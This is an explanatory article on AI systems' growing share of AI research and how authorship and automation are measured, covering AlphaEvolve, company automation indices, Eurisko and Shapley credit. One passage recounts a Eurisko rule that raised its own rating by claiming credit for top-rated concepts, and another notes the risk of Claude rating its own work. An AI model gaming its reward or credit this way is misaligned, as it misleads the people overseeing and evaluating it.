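# AI's growing part in AI research, and who counts as the author of the work

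## How AI systems came to take part in building AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to do part of the work of building the next ones. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write text and computer code. People at the companies still set the goals and approve the results, but AI systems do a growing share of the work in between. This makes it hard to say, when a model gets better, whether a person improved it with a tool or an AI system improved it with a person's permission.

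The question covers the whole of AI research, meaning all the work of developing AI systems, engineering and experiments included.

### The steps in making a new model

A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its data. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or longer, so developers try changes on small models first and include only the promising changes in the full run.

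The work begins with ideas. Someone suspects that a different mix of training data would help, or wants to know why the last model kept failing at some task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts both having ideas and choosing among them as part of this stage. The next stage is designing an experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large run has to be spread over many machines, and people watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Then someone reads the results, which usually lead to further ideas. Decisions about whether a change goes into the next full-size model, and whether the company releases that model, fall outside this cycle.

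In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI's part in AI research. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), separates the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and look for savings. The two jobs overlap a good deal in practice, but the distinction is useful because AI has taken on much more of the engineers' work than of the scientists'.

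A few terms come from this everyday work. Direction is choosing the problem, the goal and the measure of success. Programmers at a company share one body of code, and a change normally enters it through code review, in which someone other than the writer reads the change and either asks for corrections or accepts it. Merging is adding the accepted change to the shared code. An approver is a person who only accepts or rejects a piece of work, so a reviewer who rewrites half the change has done more than approve it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using other software on its own.

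### From Good's argument to AlphaEvolve

The idea that machines might do this work long predates any machine able to do it. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human being in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage sometimes omit this condition.

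Recursive self-improvement is the current name for a loop in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Nobody claims to have reached it. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It adds that such a system does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

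Good got the date wrong. organism.earth's collection of his quotations includes his estimate that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. The order of events in his argument also differs from what happened. He started with a machine that was already better than people at everything and asked what it would do next. In practice, systems that were worse than people at most things took over single pieces of AI research, and each piece was narrow enough that a person could specify it in advance. (There were isolated forerunners, such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program of around 1980 that revised some of its own rules of thumb.)

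The layout of neural networks was one such piece. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of layers of simple calculations, and someone has to choose how many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a second, much smaller network, the controller, to make these choices. The controller produced a string of settings that described a network. A program built that network, trained it to classify small photographs, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from training. This accuracy was the controller's reward, and after each batch of results an update made the controller more likely to produce the settings of accurate networks. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time and 12,800 in all.

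The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar type, but one human-designed network in the same comparison did better still, at 3.46%. People also decided nearly everything around the search. They wrote the menu, which limited each layer to, for instance, 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters (the small windows through which a layer scans an image). They chose the data and the measure of success, set the schedule by which the networks grew deeper, and used a separate search to tune the winner afterwards. The controller learned from the scores of the networks it designed, but those networks could only classify photographs, so none of them could take over its job of designing networks.

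Language models brought Good's loop a little closer, because the output of one model can become training material for another. Developers once paid people to judge whether a model's answer was good. Toner and colleagues report that language models now do this judging at massive scale, to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade solutions to problems. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, which are practice tasks on which future models learn by trial and error. He said he could never have made so many himself. This is a single anecdote, with no information about how good the environments were, but it shows how people doing this work tend to describe it, as work they do with tools.

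AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, went a step further and changed the software that trains models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
2. AlphaEvolve draws an earlier version from its database and gives it to one of Google's Gemini language models, together with other past attempts and their scores.
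3. The language model proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve applies it, runs the evaluation function and stores the new version with its score.
4. The cycle repeats, and versions that scored well become the starting points for further edits.

The team's own diagram divides the labour in two words: the human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?"

One of the programs the team gave AlphaEvolve was part of Gemini's training. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. The code that does this on a chip, called a kernel, first cuts each table into tiles. The best tile size depends on fine details of the chip, and engineers had previously worked out the rule for choosing it by hand. The team collected realistic table sizes from the kernel's users, let AlphaEvolve search for a better rule on half of them, and tested the result on the other half, scoring rules by the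 kernel's running time on real chips. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so AlphaEvolve had worked on a small part of the whole. Novikov and colleagues say that the work took days instead of several months of engineering; Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says days instead of weeks.

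Still, Gemini models had helped make the training of Gemini models cheaper, which is a very weak form of the loop Good described. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that one turn of the loop takes months. People also set up the search and checked some of its results. The search could change the tile sizes but not the multiplication itself, so a bad rule could waste time but not produce wrong answers. For another kernel, where errors were possible, human experts checked that the final version was correct for every input. Chip designers also validated a circuit change that AlphaEvolve had proposed.

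The human part of the work could also be laborious. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before these reliably led to valid solutions, which made defining the goal a research project in itself. By then AlphaEvolve was in routine use at Google. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), calls it a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing its next generation of AI chips.

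### Coding agents

AlphaEvolve needs problems that can be scored automatically, and most work at an AI company can't be. AI entered that work through ordinary programming. According to Anthropic's timeline of its own case, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops from 2021 to 2023, as at any other technology company. From 2023 to 2025 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their text editors. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents wrote and edited files directly, sometimes whole files. By June 2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. The last entry, dated "20XX?", describes agents that build and train models themselves.

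It is hard to say at which stage in this sequence the person stopped being the programmer. Copying a suggestion out of a chat window is much like looking it up in a manual. An agent that edits the file saves the person from copying, and one that also runs the code saves them from running it and reporting the error back. Each change removed a chore, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic says that in engineering, people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. Review has begun to shift to AI too, with an automated Claude reviewer now checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. This is all a company's account of its own product, which is a reason for some caution about the figures, though less about the order of events.

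AI has taken on the scientists' tasks more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better, in some cases more accurately than human experts, but they find little data on how well AI can watch over large training runs. The most ambitious case in Anthropic's account dates from April 2026, when the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method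 did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so people still had to find out whether the result was useful.

### An invented example and its two descriptions

The following case is invented, but every part of it has a near relative in the history above.

A researcher at an AI company asks an agent to make training cheaper without reducing quality. The agent comes up with 40 changes to the training method and runs 300 small experiments to compare them. It recommends one change and writes a six-page report. The researcher spends ten minutes reading the summary, asks one question and approves. The company trains its next model with the change.

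On one description, the researcher used an AI tool to make training cheaper. She picked the problem and defined success, and nothing would have entered the next model without her approval. The agent searched where she had told it to, much as the controller did for Zoph and Le. On the other description, an AI system found a way to make its own successor cheaper to train. It came up with the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, while the researcher wrote a one-sentence request and read for ten minutes before approving the change.

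Both descriptions are factually accurate. Toner and colleagues found the same split among observers of actual AI development. Some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets, or from machine code to modern programming languages, which made people faster and left them in charge of the work.

A historian could report both descriptions of the example, but a forecaster has to choose between them because they imply different limits on the pace of progress. If the researcher is making the progress, it depends on the supply of good researchers and on how much faster each of them works with better tools. If the agent is making the progress, it depends on the number of agents and the computing power to run them. A forty-hour week has room for 240 ten-minute approvals, so on this view one researcher could approve a great deal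 of research before her time became the limit.

Even with more data, the forecaster may still have to make this choice. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking signs of automation inside AI companies, including the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship, the place on a scientific paper that usually goes to whoever did most of the work. To compute that fraction, someone has to decide whose name goes first in cases like the researcher's.

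## Degrees of AI contribution and how laboratories measure them

Deciding the order of authors requires some account of how much of the work the AI did. AI companies began to publish detailed accounts in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on a proposal published that June by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

### Epoch AI's tasks and levels

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of the tasks that make up AI research, with a rating of how far current AI systems automate each one. Forecasts of automated AI research usually extrapolate trends that are easy to measure, such as growth in computing power or the length of the programming tasks that models can finish. These trends don't show which parts of a researcher's job AI can already do.

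Economists who study automation across the economy use O\*NET, an American database that divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", a description that would fit almost everything an AI engineer does.

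Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the categories as deciding what to work on, designing research ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and the hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. The running category, for example, covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the models that customers use available. Epoch AI divided a task further whenever AI might plausibly take over one part of it long before another. It also tried to divide matters of judgement more finely, such as whether a training recipe deserves a larger run, because people disagree about them.

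Each task then gets an automation level from 0 to 5. Epoch AI defines each level in one phrase, which the table splits into AI's part and the person's part.

| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Does all of it |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing write-ups | Same work, done by the same people in the same way |
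| 2, assists | Meaningful speed-ups or improvements to parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | Still makes the calls and stitches things together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request | Supervises, course-corrects and approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Works end to end | Little or no involvement |

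Epoch AI rated the tasks in the published list using its own judgement, and calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that AI systems may not need every task on a list drawn from human work. For instance, people write memos to summarise findings for colleagues, but AI systems may share information in other ways. AI could then take over the research while the rating for "write a memo" stayed low permanently.

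### Rating the training-cost example

In the invented example, the researcher asked an agent to make training cheaper and approved its recommendation after ten minutes of reading. The example should be easy to rate because it is clear who did what.

Choosing to work on training costs is level 0, because she did it alone. Coming up with the 40 possible changes, writing the code and running the 300 experiments are all level 5, because the agent did them without anyone checking its work. Interpreting the results is level 4, since she read the summary and asked a question about it. The rating for the decision to put the change into the next model depends on what one means by a decision. The agent had already narrowed 40 options down to one, and she accepted it. A rater who regards the narrowing as most of the decision would give it a 4, while one who thinks a decision belongs to whoever could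 have refused might give it a 1 or a 2.

With the higher rating, the five tasks average 3.6, between collaborating and leading. But the researcher and the AI hardly collaborated. The average combines one task that she did entirely by herself with several in which she had almost no part.

The whole job can also count as a single task, which makes it look like level 4, because the agent did most of the work from a high-level request and a person approved the output. But the person at level 4 also supervises and corrects the course, and the researcher did neither. Her ten minutes of involvement would fit just as well under level 5, which allows "little" human involvement, and neither definition specifies how brief an approval must be to count as little. This vagueness matters because people who describe the case as a researcher using a tool and people who describe it as an AI with an approver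 disagree about those ten minutes.

The difficulty comes from using one number to measure both how much of the work the AI does and how much it decides. An AI can do a lot of one and little of the other, although in most jobs people who hand over more of the work usually also give up some control over how it is done. If the researcher had dictated each of the 300 experiments and the agent had only carried them out, it would have done just as much labour but made almost none of the decisions. If instead a chatbot had suggested the winning idea during a brainstorming session and she had then spent six months testing it by hand, the project could be rated level 1, one step above no AI at all, because brainstorming is one of Epoch AI's examples of that level.

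Anthropic keeps the two questions separate when it describes the assignments it gives its staff. A newcomer gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The agent in the example worked at the middle level, whether or not anyone supervised it, because a person set the goal and the agent chose the method. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in the judgement needed to choose goals, in both engineering and research.

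### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own work and called the result the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages. It arranged them into 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the most specific categories, roughly six times the number of tasks on Epoch AI's list, and the rest are broader groupings. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

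The Indian business newspaper Mint reports that Claude was at level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Level 3 alone must therefore account for between 64% and 74% of the work.

Reporters have described Claude's role in Anthropic's research quite differently. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, replaced the company's "leads" with "drives". In November METR, which tests what AI models can do, published an eleven-week investigation into AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though METR also saw signs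 that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The index is compatible with both accounts, because readers will probably think of Claude as driving the research if they look at the 26%, and as assisting if they look at the roughly two thirds at level 3.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic's models improved over that period, and a better model can do more from a high-level request. But a task also moves from level 3 to level 4 when the person stops making decisions along the way and checks only the result. People may do this because the AI has become reliable or because they are busy, and the rating is the same either way. Level 4 also covers both a researcher who corrects an agent twenty times and one who reads a summary and approves it, so a large share of work at level 4 doesn't settle who counts as the author.

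Nothing reached level 5, partly because of how the level is defined. According to Mint, a level 5 AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. Epoch AI's looser wording allows a little human involvement and doesn't require the AI to have found the problem. Under the stricter version, a task that begins with a person's request can't reach level 5, even if no one does anything afterwards. The breadth of the categories also matters, because a broad one such as making training cheaper will nearly always include some human approval, while a narrow one such as running a batch of small experiments may include none.

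Any percentage of "work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. If the 378 most detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and a decision about the next model's design would count as much as tidying a chart. Weighting tasks by the hours staff spend on them would be more natural, but when AI takes over a task, people spend less time on it, so its weight falls as its rating rises.

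A list of tasks from July leaves out anything that people had stopped doing by then. For example, OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A task list drawn up afterwards would not include those sessions, although AI had replaced most of what went on in them. Written records may also miss some of the human contribution. A researcher who settles a project's direction over lunch leaves less for Claude to find than an agent does, because an agent's work is entirely text.

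Claude also rated Claude's share of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method that would let other companies publish comparable numbers. It isn't clear which way the ratings would be biased. A model might give AI too much credit, but it might also give too little, because it learned from a great deal of human writing in which scientists make discoveries and computers help.

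One partial remedy is to compare a model's reading with automatic software logs. Anthropic did this in a separate analysis of Claude Code, its coding agent. A model read the transcript of each session and classified its purpose, and Anthropic checked the classifications against logs that show, for example, whether anyone added or deleted lines of code. Such logs can confirm that a session produced code, but not who had the idea. For the index itself, IT之家 reports a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access close to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment team.

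### Shares of code

Figures for AI's share of code appear often, partly because counting lines doesn't require anyone to judge the work. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production (the code in actual use) and works out which of them it can attribute to Claude. Claude's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

People probably typed even less of the code than this suggests. Anthropic says that its attribution misses some of Claude's lines, and the code not attributed to Claude also includes files that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. For AI research, this wider count is arguably better, since much of the code for experiments never goes into production.

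Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Suppose an engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024, nearly all of it written by hand, and merges eight now. If Claude writes 80% of that, up to 1.6 units remain, which is more than the engineer wrote in 2024. This calculation is rough, since the eightfold increase describes a typical engineer and the 80% share describes a whole codebase. Still, it seems unlikely that people at Anthropic type more code than they did before they had agents, and one employee had written none for about five months, so much of the remainder is probably machine output too.

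Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The two companies count different things, so this figure doesn't establish that Anthropic is well ahead. New code is not the same total as lines merged to production, and the gap between Anthropic's own 80% and 90% shows how much the choice of total can matter. Google's total also includes code for its search engine, maps and email service, so much of it has nothing to do with AI research.

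Lines of code are a poor measure of contribution, even within AI research. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash. It then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect the work to take two to three days. Changing one flag may take a single line of code, so an agent's most useful work that week could hardly show up in a line count. Similarly, a researcher who saves a month of computing time by cancelling a pointless experiment adds no lines.

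People often use coding agents for tasks other than coding. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, 56% of sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning a change or understanding an existing system, and 13% for analysing data or writing prose.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives a further reason for caution. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code and that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If research consisted only of writing code, and Claude's 80% of the code took people no time, the work would go at least five times as fast. Most of the difference must come from things that a line count leaves out, such as waiting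 for experiments, reading Claude's code and deciding what to do next.

### Agent-workdays

OpenAI compares the time its agents run with the time its people work. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the human total.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The total includes agents running in parallel and subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Four agents that run for two hours each make one agent-workday, even if three of them were checking the fourth's work.

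An agent can write in a minute what takes a person an hour, but it can also spend all afternoon on an approach that was never going to work, so a ratio of 3.1 does not mean that agents add the work of three researchers for every human one. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and says that its measurements cover most agent use but not all. The true ratio for people who run experiments is therefore probably higher than 3.1, but a higher ratio would be no better a measure of how much the agents contributed.

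Anthropic has a similar measure. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the work hours of Anthropic's agents overtook those of its staff in March 2026, and that by August the agents under employees' direct control worked six times as many hours as the employees themselves. These agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so counting that time as work would make the figure five times as high for the same activity. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents are active for about 1.2 hours per human hour rather than six.

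An agent's waiting time may be more informative about authorship than its working time. An agent waits when it needs an instruction, a decision or an approval from a person, and these are the person's contributions to the work. But the length of a wait has little to do with the value of the contribution, because the person may be thinking hard about the agent's question or may be away.

Business Today reports that the share of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This work is closer to a supervisor's job than a programmer's, which fits both the view that researchers now run larger teams and the view that they have stopped doing the research.

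OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI output per day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but that its computing power had also grown considerably. More chips allow more experiments whoever designs them, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

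### What the agents' output was for

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list, but differently from Anthropic. It sorted its coding agents' output into the list's categories and counted the tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one) in each. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction.

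OpenAI says elsewhere in the same post that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but the token count adds little support for this, because decisions are short. In the invented example, the researcher wrote a one-sentence request, while the agent wrote a six-page report and the code for 300 experiments. Her share of the project, measured in tokens, would be close to zero, although she chose its goal. An important decision that an agent made in one sentence would be just as hard to detect.

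Anthropic's index and OpenAI's token count can't be used to check each other, even though both derive from the same proposal. Anthropic rated how far AI had taken over each kind of work. OpenAI measured how agents' output was divided among the kinds of work, and that division would be the same whether people did half as much work alongside the agents or twice as much.

### The research intern and how often people step in

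OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This falls around levels 3 and 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Close human direction belongs to level 3, but an agent that does several days' worth of work from one request is nearer to level 4.

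Under this definition, people turn a vague question into a "well-defined" task with a clear result before the system starts, and that step can be most of the research. A system can therefore qualify as an intern even if no one has found out whether it could have posed the problem.

How often people have to intervene is more relevant to authorship than hours or lines of code are. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the rest by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

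Agents therefore finished fewer than half of those successful tasks alone. The share is lower still among all the tasks of that length that researchers handed over, because some failed. The definition of the intern also includes tasks of a few days, which are several times as long. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern is supposed to work under direction, but it means that a person took some part during most of the longer successful tasks, as well as at the start and end.

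The number of interventions doesn't show how much a researcher contributed. A researcher who tells an agent to use the other dataset and one who notices that the agent is answering the wrong question and gives it a new plan have each intervened once, but only the second has much of a claim to the result. A task without interventions is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have needed no help or nobody may have been watching. In the invented example, no one intervened in any of the 300 experiments, and the record would have been the same if the agent had made a serious mistake in the first one that nobody noticed.

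Anthropic publishes a success rate that seems much higher. It counts a session with Claude Code as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, and a Claude model again judges this. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' rates don show whose agents need less help, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended task can be short. A correction is also narrower than an intervention. An engineer who answers an agent's question, or changes her mind about what she wants, has arguably intervened without correcting anything.

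All these measures describe how people and AI systems actually divided the work. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could have taken over some of the decisions. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

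Winning was easier than it sounds, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. So Claude might be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its advice would give up many good decisions as well as bad ones. The test also doesn't change who counts as the author of those sessions, because the researchers had chosen the next step themselves before Claude suggested one.

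## Dividing credit when neither party could do the work alone

Even a complete record of who did what may not settle how to divide the credit, because each party's work may have been useless without the other's. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, faced this problem in 1981, when he won a national war-game tournament with a fleet that his program Eurisko had designed.

### Eurisko's fleet

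Lenat describes the project in *EURISKO* (1983). The game gave each player an imaginary trillion credits to build a navy of futuristic ships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Lenat had never played it. He entered 146 concepts from the game into Eurisko by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko then changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and looked for general rules to explain why the winner had won, which it used to guide its next changes.

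The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had one tiny ship that was too agile for any normal enemy to hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when one side's only surviving ship was a lifeboat that nothing could hit. Most other players brought about twenty large ships, much like the fleet Lenat had started from. Eurisko's fleet won, and a new one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

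Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko about 40%, without showing a calculation, but thought it more significant that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the significance of the rest. He also read the results after every 12 hours or so of running time, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. Eurisko had run for 1,300 hours by the time he wrote, which would make roughly a hundred inspections.

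*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a later online discussion, includes a sceptical reading in which 40% is probably too much for Eurisko, because Lenat was trying to promote his software and Eurisko was simply a tool for simulations that would have been tedious by hand. But Lenat's account could support a higher figure. He says the mistakes he removed would have wasted a great deal of time before Eurisko corrected them. So Eurisko might have managed without his inspections if the tournament had been later, though it would still have needed the 146 concepts.

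Eurisko kept records of credit. Each concept in its memory had an entry for its creator, which was either a person or the rule that had produced it. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat once noticed a new rule whose rating kept rising. The rule did nothing useful, but it looked for the most highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

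It may now be possible to test part of Lenat's claim by letting EURISKO design a fleet with no one weeding out its mistakes. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding the program and some files for the war game in an archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. In a code collection also named *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, explains how to run the program today.

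### Taking one party away

A removal test measures a party's contribution by how much output falls when that party is gone. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses this test to define how far machines have taken over a field. For AI research, she imagines the leading AI company firing all its technical staff. She considers the research fully automated if the company's technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary.

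She also defines three milestones that apply to any field:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which machines can make any progress on their own, so that removing people costs less than 100% of output.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would increase output. Chess is past this point if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, because a human partner only adds to the cost.

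Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters would stand still without people, and output would fall by 100%. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that they produce much more together than they could separately.

Suppose a team of human researchers would make 20 units of progress in AI research in a year without AI, the AI would make 5 without the researchers, and together they would make 100. Removing the AI would cut progress by 80%, and removing the researchers would cut it by 95%. This AI has passed adequacy, since it can make some progress alone, but not parity, since losing it would reduce progress less than losing the researchers.

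The company in this example would have no obvious way of knowing that its AI had passed adequacy, short of sending its researchers home and accepting 95% less progress. As Cotra says, no one would bother to hand research over to AI systems that were only just capable of it. In April 2026 she thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, and that without people the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it already had.

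### The Shapley value

The two losses in the example show how much the work depends on each party, but they can't be shares of the credit, because 80% and 95% add up to 175%. The usual way to get shares that add up to 100% is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it with a procedure in which the parties join the project one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for the increase in output when it joins. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

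Two parties can join in only two orders. If the researchers join first, they add 20 and the AI adds the remaining 80. If the AI joins first, it adds 5 and the researchers add 95.

| Order of joining | Researchers add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers first | 20 | 80 |
| AI first | 95 | 5 |
| Average | 57.5 | 42.5 |

There is a quicker way to get the same result. The parties would produce 25 units separately, so 75 of the 100 exist only because they work together. Each party keeps what it could have produced alone and gets half of the 75:

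researchers' share = 20 + (100 − 20 − 5) / 2 = 57.5

AI's share = 5 + (100 − 20 − 5) / 2 = 42.5

Splitting the 75 equally assumes that an equal split is fair, and no measurement could confirm that. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) describes the Shapley value as an answer to what each party should get, rather than a prediction of what it will get.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel set out in *It Pays to Brag?* (2026). The shares must add up to the whole. A party that never adds anything gets nothing. Two parties that would add the same amount to every possible team get the same share. A party's credit for two projects taken together is the sum of its credit for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel find the last condition harder to defend than the first two, because projects can depend on each other.

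If only the tournament title counts, and neither Lenat nor Eurisko could have won it alone, the method sets both solo values at zero and gives each party 50%, whereas Lenat gave himself 60% and Eurisko 40%. A 60/40 split requires some difference between what the two could have done separately. One could instead count wins in the tournament's six rounds. Lenat's figures would then be right if he would have won 1.2 more rounds without Eurisko than Eurisko would have won without him. That is conceivable, since an ordinary fleet might well survive a round or two.

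### When the AI improves

Suppose the AI gets much better at working alone. The researchers still make 20 units without AI, but the AI now makes 60 without them, and together they make 110. Removing the AI would cut output by 90 units, or 82%, while removing the researchers would cut it by 50, or 45%. AI has therefore passed parity, but not Cotra's threshold for full automation, which would require it to make more than 82.5 units alone.

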